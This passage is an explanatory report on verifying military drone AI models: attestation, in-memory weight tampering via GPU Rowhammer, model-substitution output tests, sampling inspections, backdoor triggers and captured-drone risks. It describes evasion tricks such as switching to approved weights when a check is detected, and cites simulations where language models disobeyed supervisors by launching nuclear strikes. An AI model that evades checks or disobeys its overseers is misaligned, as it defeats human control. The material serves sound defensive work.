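The supplier, the air force and the legislature each have a good claim to run the verifier, and each has reason to distrust the others with it. The supplier knows best what the measurements should be, but it could add an unapproved version to the accepted list or reject the whole fleet during a contract dispute. The air force can answer queries at any hour, but a minister who orders an unlawful change can also order the verifier's staff to accept it. A legislative office is independent of both, but it probably wouldn't have staff on duty at night, and the reports would reveal sensitive details about the fleet.

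Civilian designs usually separate these powers. NVIDIA assigns the reference values and key-release rules to an authority that, by default, doesn't administer the machines. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes that when public agencies use AI to assess grant applications, an independent auditor check the attestation report. The auditor can confirm that the declared model processed the original application, but not that it judged the application well. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues) presents a prototype that runs safety tests inside a trusted execution environment, for cases where the model's provider and the auditor don't trust each other.

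The three parties can use more than one verifier, because checking a report takes only public keys, the nonce and the expected measurements. The air force could run the verifier that controls mission keys, while the legislative office receives a copy of every report and compares it with its own list of approved hashes. The supplier's weights stay secret because the reports contain only their hash. All three parties should be able to read the source code of the drone's loading program and rebuild it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if one party controls the build, the others can't be sure what it contains.

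The legislative office would need some protection against a dishonest air force. It should put its own random number in every challenge, because otherwise the air force could send it old reports. It should also hold the public keys of all 1,000 drones and treat a missing report as a failure. Someone from the office should occasionally count the aircraft, because an unregistered drone sends no reports.

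Giving the office a veto over mission keys would offer stronger protection, but a fault in its server could then ground the fleet in wartime. A reasonable compromise is to let the air force release keys without the office's approval, but to send the office every report within a day and require its signature on any change to the reference values.

Even this arrangement can't fully check a determined government. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) rated twenty ways to govern AI systems in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself, although fifteen already have commercial technology behind them. The air force is in that position because it keeps the drones in its own hangars and may be able to extract keys from their chips. Attestation gives the legislature good evidence about careless depots and outside attackers, but its inspectors also have to examine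 some of the drones directly to check the air force itself.

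## Checking a system without trusting its own report

An inspector can't rely on drone 417's attestation report if someone has extracted the key from its security chip or if the software has changed since start-up. She can still hash the weights again while the drone runs, compare its answers with those of a trusted copy, or remove its storage and read it with her own equipment.

### Weights altered in memory

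A running model uses the copy of its weights in working memory, so an attacker can change the model without changing the file on disk. One method is Rowhammer, in which a program reads certain rows of memory cells so rapidly that neighbouring rows lose charge and some of their bits flip. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to demonstrate it on a discrete GPU, Nvidia's A6000. They flipped only eight bits in the memory they attacked, but a single flip could cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to less than 0.1%.

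The damage depended on which bit flipped. The models stored each weight in 16 bits, five of which set the number's scale. If the highest of those five changes from 0 to 1, the weight becomes 65,536 times larger. The toy detector's heat weight would go from 0.7 to about 45,900, and the detector would report anything warm as a tank. Flips in the bits that hold the number's digits barely affected accuracy. A crew would soon notice a detector that had stopped working, but Lin and colleagues also cite research in which attackers used bit flips to plant a hidden backdoor.

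Error-correcting memory stores extra bits to repair a single flipped bit. It stopped the 2025 attack, but it uses about 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning tasks by 3% to 10%. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that two cloud companies left it off by default. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then defeated error correction by hammering some rows much harder than others, which produced up to 23,500 times as many flips per gigabyte. With error correction on, they could crash an A6000 about once an hour by flipping two bits together. When three bits flipped together, the memory could "repair" the data to a wrong value without reporting an error. The researchers also used such errors to take control of the machine.

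The attacker has to run a program on the same GPU as the model, so a planning server that several units share is more exposed than a drone with a fixed set of software. Exposure also depends on the type of memory. The 2025 tests produced no bit flips on Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU, and *GPUBreach* reports that no successful attack on that kind of memory was known. On the drone, an attacker who already controls the operating system would find it easier to overwrite the confidence threshold directly than to flip bits.

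Hashing the weights again during operation limits how long any such change can last. At 8 seconds per pass, hashing the drone's weights every ten minutes would take 1.3% of one processor's time, and every minute would take 13%. Loading scatters a model's layers across GPU memory, so Gan and Ghodsi designed several ways to hash them in place, which trade speed against extra memory. The software may also round or rearrange the weights as it loads them, so the authority would also have to record hashes of the weights as they appear in memory.

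Some checks reduce computation by looking for signs of damage instead of computing a full hash. *LM-Fix* (2025) describes one that detected up to 99% of single bit flips in language models, slowed the models by about 1% to 7.7%, and could restore up to 50 damaged weights per layer without reloading the model. *SILK* (2026) proposes a chip that authenticates weights every time it reads them. On a small language model, this added 0.41% to the running time, compared with 1.95% for a more conventional design. SILK hides its check values in the least significant bits of the weights, so testers would have to examine the altered version, as with a watermark.

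All these checks run on the drone itself, so a compromised operating system could still feed them a clean copy of the weights.

### Comparing answers with a reference copy

In an output test, the inspector gives the same inputs to the suspect system and to an approved copy on her own machine, then compares the answers. She doesn't need access to the suspect system's memory. Most published tests come from the language model market, where a company may advertise one model but serve some customers a cheaper one. These tests would suit the hypothetical planning server.

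Two copies of the same model can answer the same prompt differently, because language models usually choose words partly at random and different hardware rounds numbers differently. To allow for this, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared many answers at once. Their test counts the positions at which two answers contain the same token. Suppose two answers from the approved copy match in 20 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the suspect server also match in 20, and one answer from each matches in only 14. The test result is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12, whereas for identical models it would be close to zero. In the summer of 2024, they applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

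Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on unofficial resellers, warns that a pass covers only the samples tested and doesn't certify the service. A server could also use an unapproved model for only one request in ten. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses that case by measuring how unlikely each answer is under the approved model. It first corrects for settings that shift all the answers together, then counts the answers that still stand out. An adapted version of the 2024 test detected none of the one-in-ten substitutions tried, using 200 requests and thresholds that allowed for the same range of legitimate settings.

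*KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. The auditor picks questions that the genuine model answers consistently and, where useful, that a cheaper model answers differently.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, removed most of the randomness instead. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and common software adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. If the inspector's copy starts from the same random seed, it adds the same numbers. Suppose "north" scores 2.0 and "south" 1.5. Adding random numbers of 0.1 and 0.9 gives totals of 2.1 and 2.4, so both machines should choose "south". If the server chooses "north", its choice is 0.3 below the highest total. Rounding might explain a gap of 0.001, but repeated gaps of 0.3 suggest a different model or different settings. In a second version, the server also sends a compressed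 record of the model's internal values.

| Test | What the inspector needs | Detection | Differences it tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from an approved copy | Median of 77.4% across several kinds of alteration, with about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts | Random word choice, under identical settings |
| *API-TAIL* | The approved weights | At least 69% in 13 of 16 trials of one-in-ten substitution, with 200 requests | Unknown settings at 26 honest services, with false alarms at or below 6.9% |
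| *KBF* | Access to the official service | All 155 substitutions | Variation among deployments, with no false alarms in 16 controls |
| Karvonen and colleagues, tokens only | The approved weights and the seed | Near-perfect detection of weights rounded to 4 bits, within 300 tokens | Different GPUs and ways of dividing the work |
| Karvonen and colleagues, internal values | The approved weights and a modified server | The same, within 2 tokens for the smaller models | Different GPUs and ways of dividing the work |

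The averages hide some misses that would matter to an air force. In one trial, *API-TAIL* caught none of the one-in-ten substitutions when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, which is what a rollback would install. Gao and colleagues' test was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. According to *TensorCommitments* (2026), fingerprints taken from a model's last layer can miss small edits to the weights that leave that layer's values almost unchanged.

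A test that tolerates more noise also misses more faults. Karvonen and colleagues left one widely used program out of their main baseline because its harmless differences were as large as those caused by a fault they wanted to detect. Even without that program, their standard test missed a small change in one model's randomness setting when the baseline included several types of GPU.

The invented drones avoid much of this trouble because the newer ones all have the same type of computer, and their model scores images instead of choosing words at random. If the software also does its additions in a fixed order, the inspector can feed the same thousand images to drone 417 and to a sealed reference drone and require bit-for-bit identical scores.

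A drone running unapproved weights could still pass if its software detected the test and switched to a stored copy of the approved ones. Karvonen and colleagues warn of a similar trick, in which a provider runs the genuine model only for requests that look like checks. A bench test is easy to detect because, among other signs, the drone's motors are off. An inspector can make this trick harder by replaying images recorded on real missions. If drone 417 struck a bus and its log gives a score of 0.93 for a tank, the reference drone should produce 0.93 from the same image. The attacker would then have to forge the image as well as the score.

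### How many trials are enough

One formula covers both repeated tests of one system and inspections of a large fleet. If each trial has a chance *d* of revealing an alteration, and the trials are independent, then *n* trials reveal it with probability

$$\text{detection} = 1-(1-d)^n$$

Suppose someone has altered the drone's model so that it answers differently on 1% of images. The inspector has a 95% chance of seeing at least one difference by testing it on 299 randomly chosen images.

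The formula also shows that a short run of clean results proves little. *KBF* had no false alarms in 16 controls, but a test with a 17% false-alarm rate would do the same about one time in 20.

When she inspects drones instead of images, *d* is the share of the fleet that someone has altered. Her chance of finding an altered drone is slightly higher than the formula gives because she never draws the same drone twice. The figures below assume that her examination always recognises an altered drone.

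| Altered drones among 1,000 | Drones to inspect for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 300 | 9 |
| 10 | 258 |
| 1 | 950 |

An afternoon of inspections would therefore probably expose a large-scale hijacking, but a single altered drone could go undetected in almost any check short of a full inspection. Repeating the check helps if the alterations stay in place. If the inspector draws 50 drones at random each month and 10 remain altered, she has a 40% chance of finding at least one of them in any month and about 95% over six months.

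These figures are valid only if the air force can't influence the draw. The inspector should choose the serial numbers herself and announce them only on arrival, because a depot with a day's notice could reinstall the approved files. She should also follow up on every drone that is supposedly away for repair. If the ten altered drones are always reported as being in the workshop, she has no chance of finding one, however many others she inspects.

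### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

Output tests are poor at detecting an alteration designed to stay hidden. If a trigger appears in one image in a million, an inspector needs about 3 million random images for a 95% chance of including it. At one image per second, that takes about 35 days. If the trigger is a white stripe on a lorry's roof and her image library contains no such lorry, the tests will miss the alteration, and adding more images of the same kind won't help.

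Comparing exact scores catches some changes that comparing labels would miss. An attacker who retrains the model to respond to the stripe will change many weights, so its scores on ordinary images will probably shift in their last digits. But the attacker could instead leave the approved weights alone and add a small program that switches to a second set of weights when the stripe appears or a certain radio signal arrives. Until then, every score would match. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares such behaviour to a logic bomb, malicious code that stays inactive until triggered.

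Examining the drone's storage could expose the extra program and the second set of weights, but not a trigger that was already in the approved weights.

### Reading the storage on a bench

For a physical inspection, the technician switches the drone off, removes its storage and connects it to her own computer through a device that blocks writing. She copies everything, including areas that the drone's software lists as empty, and hashes each file. She compares the hashes with those in the legislative office's copy of the manifest, because the depot's copy may be false. Finally, she reads the firmware chips and compares the circuit board with photographs of an approved one, in case someone has added a component.

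If the drone encrypts its storage with a key inside its processor, she will read only scrambled data. The designers then have to give the inspectorate a way to decrypt it, which creates another key to protect. Storage devices also contain small processors of their own, and a malicious one could supply clean files to any computer that reads the device. A laboratory should therefore remove the memory chips from a few drones in each sample and read them directly. This may destroy the part, so it would be too expensive to do for all 258.

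Switching the drone off erases its working memory, along with any malicious code that existed only there. A bench inspection can therefore supplement checks on the running system but not replace them.

### When the checking tool is corrupt

An inspector's equipment can be tampered with. Ron Harris was an electronics expert at Nevada's State Gaming Control Board, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Probe of tape leak suggested*. The board's inspectors used a device to check that the chips controlling slot machines' payouts held the approved program. In the early 1990s, Harris altered the device so that it installed cheating code in the machines it tested. A machine then played normally until someone inserted coins in a particular pattern, which triggered a jackpot.

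Accomplices collected the money. *Slot cheat accomplice enters guilty plea* (Las Vegas Sun) reports that one agreed to repay $7,000, her share of two jackpots, and that Harris pleaded guilty to four counts of cheating. He received a seven-year sentence (*Slot cheater receives seven year prison term*, Las Vegas Sun). Investigators caught him after an accomplice's $100,000 keno win in Atlantic City in 1995 aroused suspicion; the inspections had not exposed him.

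More frequent inspections would have made matters worse, since each one could infect another drone. Blocking the inspection tool from writing to the drone would have prevented this, but a corrupt tool could still report a false match. An air force should therefore use two tools from teams that share no staff or code, and have each technician check some drones with both. A third party should also include drones with harmless known changes, without telling the technicians which ones. If a tool passes one of these drones, there is a problem with the tool or the technician using it.

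US election officials have used hash checks on voting machines. After the November 2020 election, Georgia had the testing laboratory Pro V&V examine a sample of its Dominion machines. The laboratory extracted their software, checked it on its own laptop and found only certified versions. In June 2022, however, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned of a flaw in the ImageCast X, one of the Dominion models that Georgia uses, though it knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the flaw in an election. The machine produced both the hash on its screen and the copy of its program that it exported for outside checks, so malicious software could falsify either. Checking the copy on a separate laptop is therefore independent only if the laptop gets that copy without relying on the machine's software.

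In 2020, Brian Mechler, who examined voting systems for Texas, found a simpler failure in the hash-checking procedure of another manufacturer, ES&S. The procedure could report a match when no proper comparison had taken place. ES&S's own staff had reportedly been running the check for some counties. Testing the procedure once with a deliberately altered file, or with no file, could have revealed the fault before anyone relied on it.

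### Inspection by another state

An inspector from a rival state faces the same technical problems, and her hosts also have good reason to hide most of the drone from her. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes limiting what she needs to see to make such inspections acceptable. It divides a weapon into open "verification zones" and closed "quarantine zones", and assumes that AI may control anything in a closed zone.

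In the hypothetical drone, the electronics that release a weapon would be open to inspection, while navigation and target recognition could stay closed. The inspector traces every path a command to fire could take to the weapon. If one starts in a closed zone, she has to assume that the AI there could fire the weapon. If the only path starts at the operator's radio link, a human decision is still necessary. Where the zones have to communicate, a short program at the boundary could accept target coordinates from the closed side but reject a command to fire. She needs to read only that program and the open zone, which is far less work than reading all of the drone's software.

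This establishes a limit on what the drone can do, but not which version it runs. The air force could replace the weights the next day without breaching the agreement. Many weapons also lack such clear internal boundaries, and Mittelsteadt expects states to add them gradually as they build new systems.

To detect later changes, the inspector can hash the open zone on the first visit and compare the result with a new hash on each later visit. Mittelsteadt argues that this protects the host's secrets because nobody can work backwards from a hash to the code. That holds for a large program, but the host would have to add a random number to a short configuration file before it is hashed, as with entries in a release log. Between visits, a sensor could monitor the faint radio emissions from the drone's electronics and report unfamiliar patterns. Mittelsteadt cites research funded by DARPA, the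 Pentagon's research agency, in which this method detected malware more than 99% of the time. The sensor for weapons is still theoretical, and ageing circuits or nearby radar could cause false alarms.

Inspectors could also look for specialised AI chips, which would reveal less about the system's design than reading its code. Finding none would be only weak evidence that a small drone carries no AI model, because an ordinary processor can run a small one.

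Arms control can succeed without catching every violation. Mittelsteadt quotes the American negotiator Paul Nitze, whose standard was to detect any militarily significant breach in time to respond. If a treaty's parties cared only about changes to 300 or more drones in a fleet of 1,000, inspecting nine at random would give them a 95% chance of finding an altered drone. A legislature worried about a coup might consider even ten altered drones intolerable, and would need to inspect 258 for the same chance.

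Confirming how another state's model will behave is much harder. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares the task with verifying the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the similar-looking SS-25. Inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent measurement for a model's future decisions, and judge that methods for interpreting a model's internal workings are not yet conclusive enough for experts to agree on the results.

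They support their concern with simulations in which language models played national leaders. All five models in a 2024 study escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and some of the twelve in a 2025 study disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. Simulations with older models can't establish how a current military system would behave, but they show that testers who run too few trials can miss rare, extreme choices.

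Fujimoto and Benz propose that states first agree on which weights, code, training data and logs to share. They also propose that states study whether monitoring the computing power used for military AI would reduce the risk. Monitoring would help only if computing power is linked to dangerous capabilities, which they present as a hypothesis. Even if the link exists, a limit on computing power would constrain how capable a model could become but would not show what it would decide. Inspectors can at least trace a circuit to check a ban on firing without an operator's command, but they have no comparable way to verify a promise that a model will never escalate a war.

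## Verifying systems that are cut off, jammed or captured

Remote attestation needs a link to the verification server, and an enemy will try to break it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s secret weapon against Russia’s drone swarms* (2025) describes Ukrainian crews on the Donetsk front who jam Russian drones from dugouts, part of a band of interference about 1,500 km long.

Jamming seldom cuts every link. According to GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war*, Ukrainian radio controls adapted from civilian software can warn of jamming and switch channels, and they have held up well. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* reports that Ukrainian jamming pushed Russian developers towards optical fibre and jam-resistant radios that relay one another's messages. But the fibre connects a drone only to its operator, not to headquarters. In the invented fleet, a common case would be drone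 417 flying on a fibre from a truck. Its operator can still consent to strikes, but neither he nor the drone has had contact with the server for two days.

During those two days, no fresh challenge arrives, so the drone can't prove to headquarters that its report is new. If the authority withdraws a faulty release, the drone keeps treating it as approved. Its clock may be wrong if it takes the time from satellite signals, which the enemy can jam or imitate. If a check fails on board, nobody outside the truck finds out.

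### Checks and updates before launch

The best time for a full check is before the drone leaves the depot, where a technician has a working connection and can read the storage on a bench. Because the drone may then spend weeks in a crate, the launcher should restart it and repeat the attestation just before take-off, using the launcher's own random challenge and a stored copy of the approved hashes. Hashing the weights takes about 8 seconds and needs no network.

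Updates also have to reach the launcher, and memory sticks used to deliver them can carry malware. UNN's *German drones for Ukraine to receive "express updates" directly on the battlefield* describes a system from the German drone maker STARK and IBM that avoids external media and can update drones after long storage. STARK's drones are already used in Ukraine, but the system runs over the German armed forces' network, and updates become available only once they are uploaded to German military servers. It is unclear whether Ukrainian units could use the system fully.

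Operators could also send the update by drone. SpaceWar reports that in a demonstration by the American company Collins, a newly launched drone passed mission software to a swarm within seconds. This method would suit a withdrawal notice or a mission file of a few kilobytes, but the invented drone's 4 GB of weights would take almost an hour to send at 10 megabits per second. Since the software would arrive after the launch check, each drone would have to verify the signatures itself.

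Crews at the front also change their drones. TechRadar reports a Ukrainian officer's view that standard equipment quickly loses its value, that frequencies, links and software need frequent adjustment, and that every unit should have its own drone laboratory. A manifest that treats each new radio setting as tampering would ground such a unit's drones or lead its crews to bypass the check. In the invented fleet, a separate identifier for the radio software and a schema of permitted radio settings would let crews retune without a new approval, provided the radio runs on its own processor.

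### How long an approval should last

After a successful check, the server can sign an approval for the drone to carry, much like the passport used in remote attestation. The approval would identify the drone and give the hash of its release, the oldest release it may run and an expiry time. The drone renews the approval whenever it has contact.

Suppose that all 1,000 drones have just renewed when they lose contact, and that 2% of outages outlast 24 hours and 0.2% outlast 72.

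| Approval lasts | Drones that stand down | Longest time a withdrawn version can keep flying |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 20 | 24 hours |
| 72 hours | 2 | 72 hours |
| Indefinitely | 0 | Until the drone regains contact |

A day after losing contact, 20 drones are still out of contact. If the authority withdrew the release just after they lost contact, the 24-hour limit makes them stand down, while the 72-hour limit lets them keep flying the withdrawn version. Under the longer limit, 18 of them regain contact before their approvals expire. The shorter limit causes 18 more stand-downs but prevents up to two more days of flying the withdrawn version. If a drone checks the expiry time only before launch, it can fly the withdrawn version past either limit by up to the length of one flight.

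These averages would mislead a commander, because outages come in clusters. Under a 24-hour limit, an enemy who jams one sector for 30 hours could ground all 200 drones there, perhaps just before an attack. It seems best to issue 24-hour approvals for routine patrols and 72-hour approvals for units entering a heavily jammed area, and to shorten both when engineers suspect a serious fault.

An expiry time also gives attackers a reason to tamper with the clock, as it does for update files, and an attacker who moves the clock forward can ground the drone. The drone doesn't need satellite time to check the expiry. A small battery-powered clock that the drone's main software can't reset would be enough, because a quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by only about 5 seconds in 72 hours.

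Broadcasting numbers instead of sending individual challenges doesn't remove the need for this clock. *Epoch Markers* (Fossati, Pan and Bormann, 2025) proposes a standard form of such "time ticks" for devices that can't rely on their own clocks. But a drone that has received none for two days can't tell from the last one how much time has passed.

### A verifier in the truck

A local verifier on a vehicle or ship can renew approvals without headquarters. For example, a truck serving 40 drones would hold the approved hashes and the drones' public keys. Its verifier would send each drone a fresh challenge over optical fibre and sign a new approval if the answer is right. Because an enemy might capture the truck, headquarters should limit its signing key to those 40 drones and to perhaps seven days. The truck could still renew approval for a release that headquarters has withdrawn since their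 last contact.

In *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale*, Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2022) showed that a verifier fits on a drone, although theirs checked the ground station and not the aircraft. They built the system for a surveillance drone under a programme run by the Pentagon's DARPA. The drone challenges the station and evaluates its signed evidence, and a filter passes messages only from stations on the trusted list. The system ran on a small commercial computer board and withstood a variety of simulated attacks.

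Petz, Jurgensen and Alexander (2021), in *Design and Formal Verification of a Copland-based Attestation Protocol*, used a program to search for ways to deceive the same kind of check. When they assumed nothing about how the ground station isolated its software, the program found 74 distinct attacks. In one, the attacker waits until the station has checked its measuring tool, corrupts the tool, uses it to hide a change in the flight-planning software, and then repairs the tool. The designers ruled out many such attacks by running a second measuring tool outside the station's main operating system. A truck that verifies armed drones needs the same separation, because an attacker is likely to reach its planning software first.

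A verifier can also travel to the equipment it checks. *Optimizing Age of Trust and Throughput in Multi-Hop UAV-Aided IoT Networks* (2025) proposes a drone that lands beside remote sensors, plugs in by USB and checks them. Each check may take a few minutes. This method suits unattended equipment that has no security chip.

### Old releases and drones in storage

A counter that only goes up blocks rollback, but it doesn't fully protect a drone that has missed several releases. Suppose a drone went into storage with release 6 and missed release 7, which had the ambulance error, and release 8, which corrected it. An attacker can offer the drone release 7, which has a valid signature and a higher number than 6. Moran describes this threat in an early draft of an internet standard for firmware updates.

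Expiry dates on update files help only if the stored drone's clock has kept running. The signed approval protects better because it names the oldest permitted release. When a technician takes the drone out of storage, she loads an approval that names release 8, and the drone advances its counter to 8 before it accepts any software. The drone then rejects release 7, even if the link goes down a minute later.

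### Drones that check one another

When a group of drones can reach one another but not the server, they can share the work of attestation. *SEDA* (Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, 2015) was the first published scheme for this. Before the check, neighbouring devices exchange certificates of their approved software and agree on shared keys. The check then works as follows for a group of eight drones.

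1. The truck sends a random challenge to drone 1.
2. Drone 1 passes a request to its neighbours, which pass it on until it has reached every drone once. The path of the request forms a tree.
3. Each drone measures its software and reports to the drone above it, which compares the result with the certificate.
4. Each drone adds up how many drones below it passed and sends the total upwards.
5. Drone 1 signs the final count together with its own measurement.

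If someone has altered drone 8, the truck receives a count showing that only six of the seven other drones passed, and it rejects the group. The basic scheme doesn't identify the altered drone, but an extension adds a list of the drones that failed.

Asokan and colleagues simulated groups of 10 to 1,000,000 devices. Verifying a million devices arranged in a tree took under 25 seconds on 8 MHz chips and under 1.6 seconds on 24 MHz chips. The time grew only with the depth of the tree, whereas in a single chain it grew in proportion to the number of devices. In later simulations, *SANA* (2016) reports 2.5 seconds for a million devices, and *Toward a Secure and Scalable Attestation* reports 5.3 seconds for 50,000.

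These results are for small devices with little software. Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols*, compared 40 schemes for checking groups of devices. Most measure only the memory that holds program instructions, so they would miss a replaced model. Including the hypothetical drone's weights would add about 8 seconds to the check for the whole group, because all the drones can hash at the same time.

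Movement makes the check harder. SEDA allows a group to fly in formation, but each device must keep the same neighbours until the check ends. In *ERASMUS* (2017), devices measure themselves on a schedule and store the results, so the group has to stay connected only long enough to collect them. *PADS* (2018) is for networks whose layout changes constantly. Each device checks itself and passes on what it has learned about the others until all of them agree. The truck can then query any one of them about the whole group.

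SEDA also counts a silent device as compromised. That is reasonable in a factory, but under jamming it would wrongly flag drones that are merely out of range. Ahmadi and colleagues note that some schemes, including PADS, report "unresponsive" separately from "unhealthy", and a military scheme should do the same. *ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer design that protects owners against a dishonest cloud administrator, but it runs through a cloud service, so it doesn't suit a group that has lost its link.

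A group can also test its members' behavior. In *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026), a swarm manager mixes small test tasks, such as a quick flight to a set point, with real ones and uses the results to update its estimate of whether each drone is hostile. Other drones add their own observations, in case a hostile drone behaves well while the manager is testing it. Such tests could expose a drone that ignores orders, but not one that runs unapproved weights and flies normally.

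The figures for large groups all come from simulations. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) still lists lightweight, distributed attestation for drone fleets as future research. Slides from 2024 by seL4, which develops a mathematically verified operating-system core, include a small tube-launched US Army drone among the demonstration platforms for a project that covers attestation throughout a system's life. That is closer to a field trial than a simulation, though it involves one type of drone rather than a swarm.

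### A log to read on return

A drone that can't report during a mission can keep a log instead. It adds an entry each time it loads a file, receives an order, fails a check or fires, and its security chip protects the log the same way it protects the start-up log. When the drone returns, the truck checks the log against the chip's signed register value, which exposes any deleted or edited entry.

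The log can include scheduled self-measurements like those in ERASMUS. Hourly measurements would take little processor time and could reveal a change that someone reversed before landing. Malicious software can still write false entries once it takes control. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its log, so its launcher should keep records of the launch check and the operator's orders, and the drone should transmit its last register value while it still has a link.

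### What to do when a check fails

A failed check may mean that someone altered the software, that an approval expired during jamming, or that a crew replaced a camera and forgot the calibration file. The system can refuse to operate, switch to a simpler approved mode, or continue and record the failure.

Refusal is safest when the drone is cheap and its software is in doubt. The commander loses the use of one aircraft for a day, whereas an altered drone might attack his own troops. Refusal is also the only one of these responses that reliably keeps unlawfully altered weapons out of action. But an enemy can trigger refusals to disable systems without shooting them down. He can jam a sector until approvals expire, fake satellite time signals, or corrupt one byte in a file on the update server. If a warship's missile defence refuses to start during an attack, the crew could die. Nuclear weapons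 designers face a similar conflict between reliability and preventing unauthorised use.

A simpler mode preserves some military value. Drone 417 might fly with its weapon locked and send pictures, or let the operator aim by hand with the targeting model switched off. Fixed start-up code has to select this mode and load it from separate, protected storage, because suspect software can't be trusted to switch itself off. Testers must approve the mode in advance. It must never permit anything the full version forbids, because an attacker would then cause a failure in order to reach it.

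The case for continuing is strongest when people will die if the system stops, as on the warship, and when the failure is probably harmless. But crews used to harmless failures will ignore a serious one, and the log will then be useful only to investigators.

The response to a failed check should depend on how easily an enemy can cause the failure. An enemy can make an approval expire by jamming from many kilometres away, but usually needs access to the drone's files to cause a weight mismatch. For the invented fleet, a mismatch should therefore lock the weapon. If the hashes still match and only the approval has expired, the drone could use its simpler mode until the truck renews the approval. A drone already in the air should lock its weapon and fly home instead of shutting down.

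### What a captured drone gives away

Armies often lose drones, and some come down intact. Janes describes the security of most consumer drones used in Ukraine as rudimentary, while larger military types such as the American MQ-9 and the Turkish TB2 generally have strong encryption. Designers should assume that a captor with enough time will read everything on board, and that tamper-resistant parts only delay this.

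| On the drone | What the captor gains | How to limit the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Public keys for checking releases | Nothing secret | Keep every release-signing key off the drone |
| The drone's own secret key | The ability to impersonate drone 417 | Give each drone a different key and cancel it on loss |
| Mission file | One mission's area and targets | Load one mission at a time |
| Weights | A copy of the model to study for mistakes | Encrypt the storage and plan for a replacement model |

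When a system is captured, the hardest loss to repair is that of the model weights. The captor can test the model on thousands of pictures until he finds a paint pattern that hides his vehicles from it. Issuing new keys doesn't prevent this, and a retrained model needs a new approval.

If all 1,000 drones shared one secret key, a single capture would let the enemy impersonate any of them and read every mission file encrypted for the fleet. If each drone has its own key, the air force only has to cancel the captured drone's key. It can still encrypt each 4 GB release once, under a random key, and then encrypt only that 32-byte key separately for each drone. This adds a few tens of kilobytes, whereas encrypting the whole release separately for each drone would take 4 TB. Moran recommends minimizing the individually encrypted part in this way. The random key should change with every release,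 so that a drone captured today can't decrypt next month's model.

An enemy can sometimes take a system's keys without physically capturing it. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) describes a test in which friendly hackers entered a small drone through its camera software, reached its encryption keys, overwrote them and took control from their own ground station. The developers responded by isolating parts of the onboard software from one another.

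Group attestation can make the capture of one device more damaging. Asokan and colleagues cite military drones as a realistic target for physical attack, and warn that an attacker with the keys of one captured device can forge results for every device below it in the tree. If drone 1 had four neighbours that divided the rest of the fleet equally, capturing one neighbour would let an attacker forge results for about 250 drones. Requiring two drones at different levels to check each drone prevents this unless the enemy captures two neighbours.

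The group can also watch for missing members. In *DARPA* (a scheme that shares the agency's name), Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues rely on an estimate that opening a chip to extract its keys takes from several hours to weeks. Each device regularly broadcasts a signed "heartbeat", and the others record any that are missing. If extraction takes at least 4 hours, messages take up to a minute and clocks differ by up to a minute, the interval between heartbeats can be anywhere from just over 4 minutes to just under 3 hours 57 minutes. The scheme assumes that the network stays connected. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that lost links cause false alarms, and jamming would cause many of them.

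When a drone fails to return, the air force knows it is missing without needing heartbeats. It should cancel the drone's key at once and send every truck notice of the cancellation. A truck that is cut off won't receive the notice, but a captured drone's approval still expires within 72 hours, possibly before the captor has extracted the key. If the drone reappears, the crew should treat it as unapproved hardware until a laboratory has taken it apart.

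## Weapons that learn in the field and the approval of changes

An inspector checks a drone against a fixed set of files. If the drone learns during use, its weights change, and it fails the check even though nobody has tampered with it.

One training step can cause this. The toy detector multiplies heat by 0.7 and outline by 0.3, and it scores a lorry at 0.81. Suppose the mission's threshold is 0.85, the lowest value the invented schema permits, so the detector doesn't report the lorry. The drone then passes a tank with its engine off, which has heat 0.2 and outline 0.9. The tank scores 0.14 + 0.27 = 0.41, but the operator recognises it and marks it as a tank. The correct score was 1, so the error is 0.59. A common training rule multiplies the error by each input and adds a small fraction of the result, here a tenth, to that input's weight.

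| Weight | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.7 | 0.1 × 0.59 × 0.2 = 0.0118 | 0.7118 |
| Outline | 0.3 | 0.1 × 0.59 × 0.9 = 0.0531 | 0.3531 |

The tank's score rises only to 0.46, so the detector would still miss it. But the lorry's rises to 0.852, and the detector now reports it as a tank. The operator's label, though correct, made the drone more dangerous to lorries.

### Learning on the drone and retraining at base

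A weapon can select targets by itself without learning in use. Just Security describes a Russian loitering munition, the V2U, that can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets without an operator, all of which it could do with frozen weights.

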